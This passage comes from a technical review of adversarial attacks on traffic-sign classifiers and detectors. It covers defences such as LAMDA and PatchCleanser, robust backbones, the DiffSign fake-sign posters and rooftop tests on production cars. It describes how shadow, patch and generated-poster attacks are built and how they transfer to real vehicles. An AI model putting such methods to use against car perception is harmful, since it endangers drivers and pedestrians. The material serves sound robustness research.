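| LISA | ViT-B/16 | 60.2% → 70.3% | 43.3% → 44.7% | 43.6% → 46.5% |

LAMDA raised accuracy in all 24 combinations, while each of the nine other defences in the comparison lowered it in at least one. JPEG compression, for instance, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on GTSRB under stickers by 8.7 points but lowered it under shadows by 11.8. The comparison covered only methods that train on clean images, so it left out adversarial training.

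The content of the text seems to matter. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with irrelevant text, its accuracy under shadows on GTSRB was 6.4 points lower than with normal training. With the real text, the description loss alone added 3.0 points, the name loss alone 4.9, and the two together 12.5. Doubling the weights of both losses made the network less accurate than the baseline on clean images and under the light attack.

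Part of the improvement may come from better training in general. The normally trained ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 96.0% on GTSRB, while the one Pavlitska and colleagues trained reached 99.2%. With LAMDA, all four networks reached 99.99%, or about one error in 10,000 images. That is surprisingly high for four such different networks and would be worth checking in a second study.

Among the undefended networks, the two transformers did best under shadows on GTSRB, with 71% and 68% compared with 61% and 57% for the ResNets, but on LISA all four were within about three points of each other. ViT-B/16 was the weakest network against light on GTSRB and against stickers on LISA. Training often made as large a difference as the choice of network. For example, ResNet-18 with LAMDA did better under shadows on GTSRB than Swin-T without it.

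### Shadows made for another network

MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed all these attacks on GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, the two small classifiers from the original sticker study, then showed the same altered images to every other network. The undefended accuracies of those networks therefore measure how well the attacks transfer, not how well each network resists a shadow designed for it. The transformers may lead on GTSRB because the shadows came from a convolutional network, although the LISA attacks did too.

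The shadow attack is far stronger when the attacker can query the target network. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced the attack in *Shadows can be Dangerous*. They simulated a triangular shadow by multiplying the lightness of the pixels inside it by 0.43, the average they measured in real photographs. A search program then used the network's confidence scores alone to move the triangle's corners and lower confidence in the right label. It needed on average about 130 queries for GTSRB-CNN and 90 for LISA-CNN. The attack succeeded on 90.5% of images with GTSRB-CNN and 98.2% with LISA-CNN.

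Those networks differ from the four in the LAMDA tests, so the figures can't be compared directly. But an undefended network with 57% to 71% accuracy under shadows that weren't tailored to it could still have very low accuracy under tailored ones. The same applies to the networks trained with LAMDA, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave tests against attackers with direct access to the network for later work.

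They also printed two bars for a "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The four normally trained networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the LAMDA versions did so in 12. This is encouraging, but all 16 cases involve the same sign.

### A proof and a test

Xiang and colleagues show that measured accuracy can depend on the attacker's effort. They attacked PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer as its classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet images, first with 100 steps at one random patch position and then with 200 steps at ten positions. Accuracy fell from 77.2% under the first attack to 69.9% under the second. A stronger attack might lower it further, but not below the certified accuracy of 63.6%.

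On traffic signs, the normally trained ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser scored 74.6% under the tested patches but had a certified accuracy of 4.8%, so its accuracy against the strongest possible patch could be anywhere between the two. Mask-aware training narrows the range to between 60.0% and 85.7%. The LAMDA results give only upper limits on accuracy against the strongest attack, such as the 73.9% that ResNet-18 reached under shadows.

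The proof covers far fewer kinds of attack, though. It allows one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, or about 9 centimetres across on a 60-centimetre-wide sign that fills the picture. The two printed bars in the LAMDA test covered about 19% of the sign, and a shadow can cover more. PatchCleanser can handle two patches if the classifier labels the image correctly under every combination of four masks, which is harder. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch of 2% and 45.8% for two patches of 1% each.

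A certificate also applies to a clean image with a known label, but a car's camera supplies unlabelled images, some of which may already carry a patch. The car could instead check whether the classifier gives every masked copy the same label as the unmasked image. But if a patch has fooled the classifier, covering the patch restores the correct label, and the labels no longer all match. Zhou and colleagues prove that such a check can therefore never certify a patched image that fools the classifier if the clean original passed the check.

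Their own method, MRCert, uses up to four masks to avoid this. On ImageNet with a vision transformer and 16-pixel patches, it certified the right label for 35.1% of the patched images that had fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. However, MRCert had a lower certified accuracy on clean images, 57.8% against PatchCURE's 63.5%.

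## From classifiers to detectors and commercial cars

The sign classifiers in the earlier tests received cropped signs, but a car has to find a sign in its view of the street before reading it. An object detector does both jobs, and many detectors are built on an image classifier such as ResNet-50. The classifier's robustness carries over to the detector fairly well, but attack success rates carry over to real cars much less reliably.

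### ResNet-50 as a backbone

A classifier's final layers discard position, because the label "cat" doesn't depend on where the cat is. To turn ResNet-50 into a detector's backbone, engineers remove the last averaging step and the fully connected layer, and keep the grids of features from the earlier layers. For an image 800 pixels high, the network's four stages produce grids 200, 100, 50 and 25 positions high. The fine grids locate objects precisely, while the coarse ones carry more information about what the objects are. Many detectors add a feature pyramid, which enlarges the coarse grids and merges them with the finer ones to help detect small objects.

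Detectors use these features differently. In Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, a small network proposes boxes that probably contain an object, and a second stage labels each box and adjusts its edges. One-stage detectors, such as SSD, FCOS and the YOLO series, skip the proposals and predict a label and a box at each grid position. DETR is a transformer detector with a fixed number of learned queries, each of which gathers information from the whole grid and predicts one object or none.

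Training usually starts with an ImageNet-trained backbone and then fine-tunes the whole detector on images with labelled boxes. The loss has two parts:

L = L_class + L_box.

The first is high when labels are wrong and the second when boxes are badly placed. An attacker can raise either part or both.

Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector finds objects without false alarms. Under AP50, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size can therefore be shifted sideways by up to a third of its width and still count.

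### Defences that failed against smaller steps

In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested three published detector defences, MTD, CWAT and AARD. They used PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Earlier tests had used FGSM, or PGD with steps as large as the whole budget. If PGD starts from the original image, steps of that size can only change a pixel value by −8, 0 or +8. Li and colleagues took 20 steps of 2, which allows nine different changes and a much finer search. These are the AP50 results for SSD when the attack raises the classification loss:

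| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 1.3% |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8% | 20.7% |
| MTD | 55.3% | 19.6% |
| CWAT | 54.2% | 21.0% |
| AARD | 75.4% | 0.7% |

The AARD paper reported 41.5% under this kind of attack. Li and colleagues tested AARD's released code and weights with the same budget, changing only the step size, and AARD did worse than a detector with no defence. AARD relies on a component that tells attacked images from clean ones, and they found that this component detected only large changes. MTD and CWAT offer some protection, but no more than plain adversarial training, which is simpler.

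### Starting from a robust backbone

All of these defences began with a backbone trained on clean images. Li and colleagues instead started with a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector adversarially, with the backbone learning at a tenth of the normal rate. For Faster R-CNN, this raised AP50 from 19.0% to 32.2% under attack and from 58.5% to 69.7% on clean images.

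Their recipe changes several things at once, but they also tested the parts separately.

| Backbone's ImageNet training | Optimiser | Backbone's learning rate | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | SGD | Full | 44.6% | 15.7% |
| Adversarial | SGD | Full | 64.7% | 29.0% |
| Adversarial | AdamW | Full | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7% | 32.2% |
| Adversarial | AdamW | Zero | 64.5% | 30.0% |

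The first two rows differ only in how the backbone was trained on ImageNet, and their scores under attack differ by 13.3 points. In the last row, the backbone was never trained on detection images, yet the detector came within about two points of the best result. Most of the robustness therefore came from ImageNet training. The third row shows that careless fine-tuning can destroy much of it.

When Li and colleagues trained a detector with a standard backbone for ten times as long on the detection images, its robustness levelled off well below what they achieved with an adversarially trained backbone. Their method uses each gradient to update both the weights and the attack, so fine-tuning takes about as much compute as standard training. Training a backbone adversarially on ImageNet takes three or four times as long as standard training, but anyone can download one already trained.

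### Backbone against detector design

Li and colleagues then compared backbones and detector types on COCO, which has 80 object classes, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives each detector's AP50 under an attack on the classification loss, after adversarial training on COCO. DN-DETR is a version of DETR that trains faster.

| Detector | ResNet-50, standard on ImageNet | ResNet-50, adversarial on ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T, adversarial on ImageNet |
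|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 18.6% | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| FCOS (one-stage) | 17.7% | 25.2% | 31.7% |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | 18.4% | 27.7% | 32.0% |

With the same backbone, the three types of detector differ by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the robust ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, which has a similar number of parameters, adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. Li and colleagues concluded that the backbone matters more than the rest of the detector.

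The conclusion holds for this attack, but the detector types differ more under others. When the attack raises both parts of the loss, with extra weight to balance the classes, Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 scores 29.3% and FCOS 24.0%.

ConvNeXt-T's lead also partly reflects training, because different teams had trained it and ResNet-50. Li and colleagues tried two adversarially trained copies of ConvNeXt-T, with ImageNet accuracies under AutoAttack of 44.4% and 48.8%. In Faster R-CNN, AP50 under attack was 2.6 points higher with the more robust copy, a gain of about 0.6 points for each point of ImageNet robustness. Replacing ResNet-50, which scored 36.4% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with the more robust ConvNeXt-T gave about the same ratio. For FCOS, the ratio was about 0.5 in both comparisons, but for DN-DETR the two ratios differed by a factor of two. A detector seems to benefit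 from a robust backbone whether the robustness comes from architecture or training.

Attacks also transferred slightly better between detectors with the same backbone. DN-DETR with ResNet-50 had an AP50 of 49.1% without an attack. Attacks made on the other two ResNet-50 detectors reduced this to about 34%, and attacks made on the three ConvNeXt-T detectors reduced it to between 35% and 36%, so the attack was fairly weak with either backbone.

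As a practical test, Li and colleagues moved computation into the backbone by adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T's third stage and making the rest of the detector narrower or shallower. AP50 under attack rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points, and all three detectors ran at least as fast as before.

They suggest that the backbone matters more because it comes first and can suppress an adversarial change before later layers amplify it. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into two parts with about the same number of parameters and trained one part adversarially while freezing the other. Accuracy under PGD was 38.6% when they trained the early part and 9.9% when they trained the late part. However, ResNet-50 has most of its parameters in its last few blocks, so an equal split puts roughly 13 of the 16 blocks in the early part. The early part's advantage may come partly from having many more layers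 to adjust.

All three ResNet-50 detectors remained weak on small objects, with average precision between 5% and 7% under attack on COCO's stricter measure, which averages over ten levels of overlap. This matters for road signs, which look small until the car is close. The COCO tests include no VGG, ResNeXt or DenseNet backbone.

### Posters that detectors read as signs

Detectors allow two kinds of attack that don't apply to a classifier given a cropped sign. A hiding attack stops the detector from finding a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it find a sign that isn't there. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an appearing attack called DiffSign.

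DiffSign uses Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The attacker describes something like a stop sign but replaces the word "STOP" with, for example, a ghost. The attack then adjusts the program's starting noise, along with part of its text input, to minimise

L = L_s + λ · L_d.

L_d is low when the detector is confident that it sees the target sign, and L_s is low when the picture matches the harmless part of the description. In a survey, only 21% of people took the resulting pictures for a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign.

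Ma and colleagues made the pictures with YOLO v5 as the source model and printed them as posters 60 centimetres wide. They filmed a fake stop sign from up to 30 metres away on a sunny day and also pasted it digitally onto 1,000 street and other scenes. The table shows the share of frames or images in which each detector reported a stop sign.

| Detector | Outdoors | Digital test |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 (source) | 92% | 82.2% |
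| YOLO v3 | 94% | 92.8% |
| YOLO v4 | 64% | 78.6% |
| YOLO v11 | 81% | 84.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 98% | 100% |
| DETR | 99% | 42.0% |

The attack transferred very well to all six other detectors outdoors, and three of them were easier to fool than YOLO v4 by more than 30 points. DETR was almost always fooled outdoors but was the hardest to fool in the digital test, which used rotated posters and varied backgrounds, so the ranking isn't stable. Ma and colleagues used each detector's default official settings and don't name the backbones, so readers can't sort these results by network family.

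The posters may transfer well because they still resemble the sign they imitate. In a test that removed one feature at a time, the attack succeeded 82% of the time without the text but only 62% without the sign's shape. If many detectors rely on a red octagon, a picture that keeps the octagon should fool many of them, whatever their backbones. SIB, an older attack of the appearing type, optimises individual pixels. In the digital test, it fooled its source detector 98.6% of the time but no other detector more than 20.4% of the time.

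### One car on a test track

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first test on a production car. Engineers at Harman, a car-electronics company, altered speed-limit signs to make a small multi-scale classifier misread them. They combined the C&W attack with expectation over transformation, and used only shades of grey so that the changes would look like wear.

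The engineers had no access to the car's software and expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool it, so they filtered the signs before printing any. They showed about 1,500 on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a second network, a classifier based on DenseNet. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the unaltered sign correctly. The engineers then chose a smaller set by hand, printed it at full size, and drove past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h.

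About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. This clearly shows that an attack can transfer from a classifier to a car. But the rate is a poor guide to how well an average adversarial sign would work, because the engineers had discarded more than nine in ten signs before the test. They printed none of the signs that had failed on the DenseNet, so the test could not show whether the filter helped. They also counted it as a success when the car's sign recognition froze for about a minute, so some of the successes were not misreadings.

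### Four cars on a rooftop

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four cars. The cars were four of these five models, with the extra one listed to keep the manufacturers anonymous: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

They reproduced three published attacks that put patches on a real sign: RP2, which extends the 2017 sticker attack to detectors; the hiding version of SIB; and a 2022 attack called FTE. They computed each attack on YOLO v5 and on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which gave six altered versions of a stop sign and six of a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They then drove each car three times past every altered sign of a type it could normally recognise, at 5 mph on a car park roof. All four cars recognised the unaltered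 signs every time.

| Car | Stop signs hidden | Speed-limit signs hidden | Remembers signs it has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Not supported | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, both on all three runs. In the original papers, the attacks had transferred to other academic models 51.6% of the time on average. The transfer rates of individual attacks were also a poor guide to which would work on a car. FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed in every run here. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time, yet the version computed on the ResNet-50 detector hid the stop sign from C2 on every run. The other success was SIB computed on YOLO v5, so neither source model has a clear advantage.

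Three runs can't rule out an attack that works occasionally, since one that hid the sign half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild the attacks from the papers because none of the original teams had released its code, and their version of SIB was much stronger than the original. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate includes every car the five brands sold, and they tested only one model each from four of those brands.

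### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory might explain many of the failures. To test this, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there. These cars kept the sign and its location in memory until they had passed the spot, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking typically discards an object within three seconds.

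Hiding a sign is much harder when the car remembers signs it has detected, because the attack fails if the car detects the sign even briefly during its approach. Memory also makes it easier to fake a sign, since one brief false detection is enough.

Suppose the approach contains m periods, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each period with probability x, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to work in all of them, and an appearing attack in at least one:

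hiding: xᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

| Periods | Hiding, x = 50% | Appearing, x = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of these formulas to their own outdoor recordings of altered stop signs. RP2 hid the sign from its target detector in 56.8% of frames, averaged over distances up to 30 metres. It worked every time beyond 25 metres but 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Its predicted success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%. For transfer attacks on six other detectors, the average success rate across the three methods fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

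Adding memory to the model can also reverse which attack works better. In single frames, SIB's hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as its appearing attack on the detectors they were designed for. With memory, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%.

However, memory can't fully explain the rooftop results. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it doesn't store signs in memory. Two attacks on C2, which does, hid the stop sign throughout the approach. The formulas also treat each period as an independent chance, but every combination of attack and car in the rooftop tests either always worked or never did. Whatever makes an attack fail on a particular car seems to persist for the whole drive.

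Driving slowly also made the test harder for the attacker. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 at 30 mph. If an attack hid the sign in 90% of one-second periods, the formula would give it a 10% chance of hiding the sign for 22 periods in a row and a 66% chance for 4. The same signs might therefore fool a detector more often on a real road, although motion and distance could weaken them in other ways.

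Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past DiffSign posters ten times for each arrangement, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs, which fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. The attacks and signs differed from those on the rooftop, and the cars may have too, so memory is probably not the only reason for the contrast. A fair test would run a hiding attack and an appearing attack from the same source on the same car.

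### From a success rate to a vehicle

A high attack success rate on a classifier shows a weakness in that network and can help an attacker choose which signs to print. The rate is not the probability that a car will misread the sign, because that also depends on whether the detector finds the sign, how the car combines successive frames, and what it does with the result.

The effect of the classic sticker attack, which makes a stop sign read as a speed limit, can depend heavily on how a car combines successive readings. Suppose the attack fools a classifier in 80% of photographs and fails only at close range. A car that stores its first reading and ignores later ones would always be wrong, while a car that replaces each reading with the next would correct itself before reaching the sign. The 80% rate therefore doesn't determine whether the attack would succeed against a car. Wang and colleagues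 raise this question about cars with memory but do not test attacks that make one sign read as another.

A false reading on a dashboard does not always lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Ma and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs and for the SIB poster in none. In their outdoor recordings, SIB worked only from about 15 metres, even on the detector it was designed for. A detection that late could still put a false sign on the dashboard, but it may leave too little time to brake.

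The tests on cars do not show whether VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt or DenseNet makes a vehicle safer. The researchers knew the architecture of the networks they used to compute their attacks, but not the architecture of any network inside a car.
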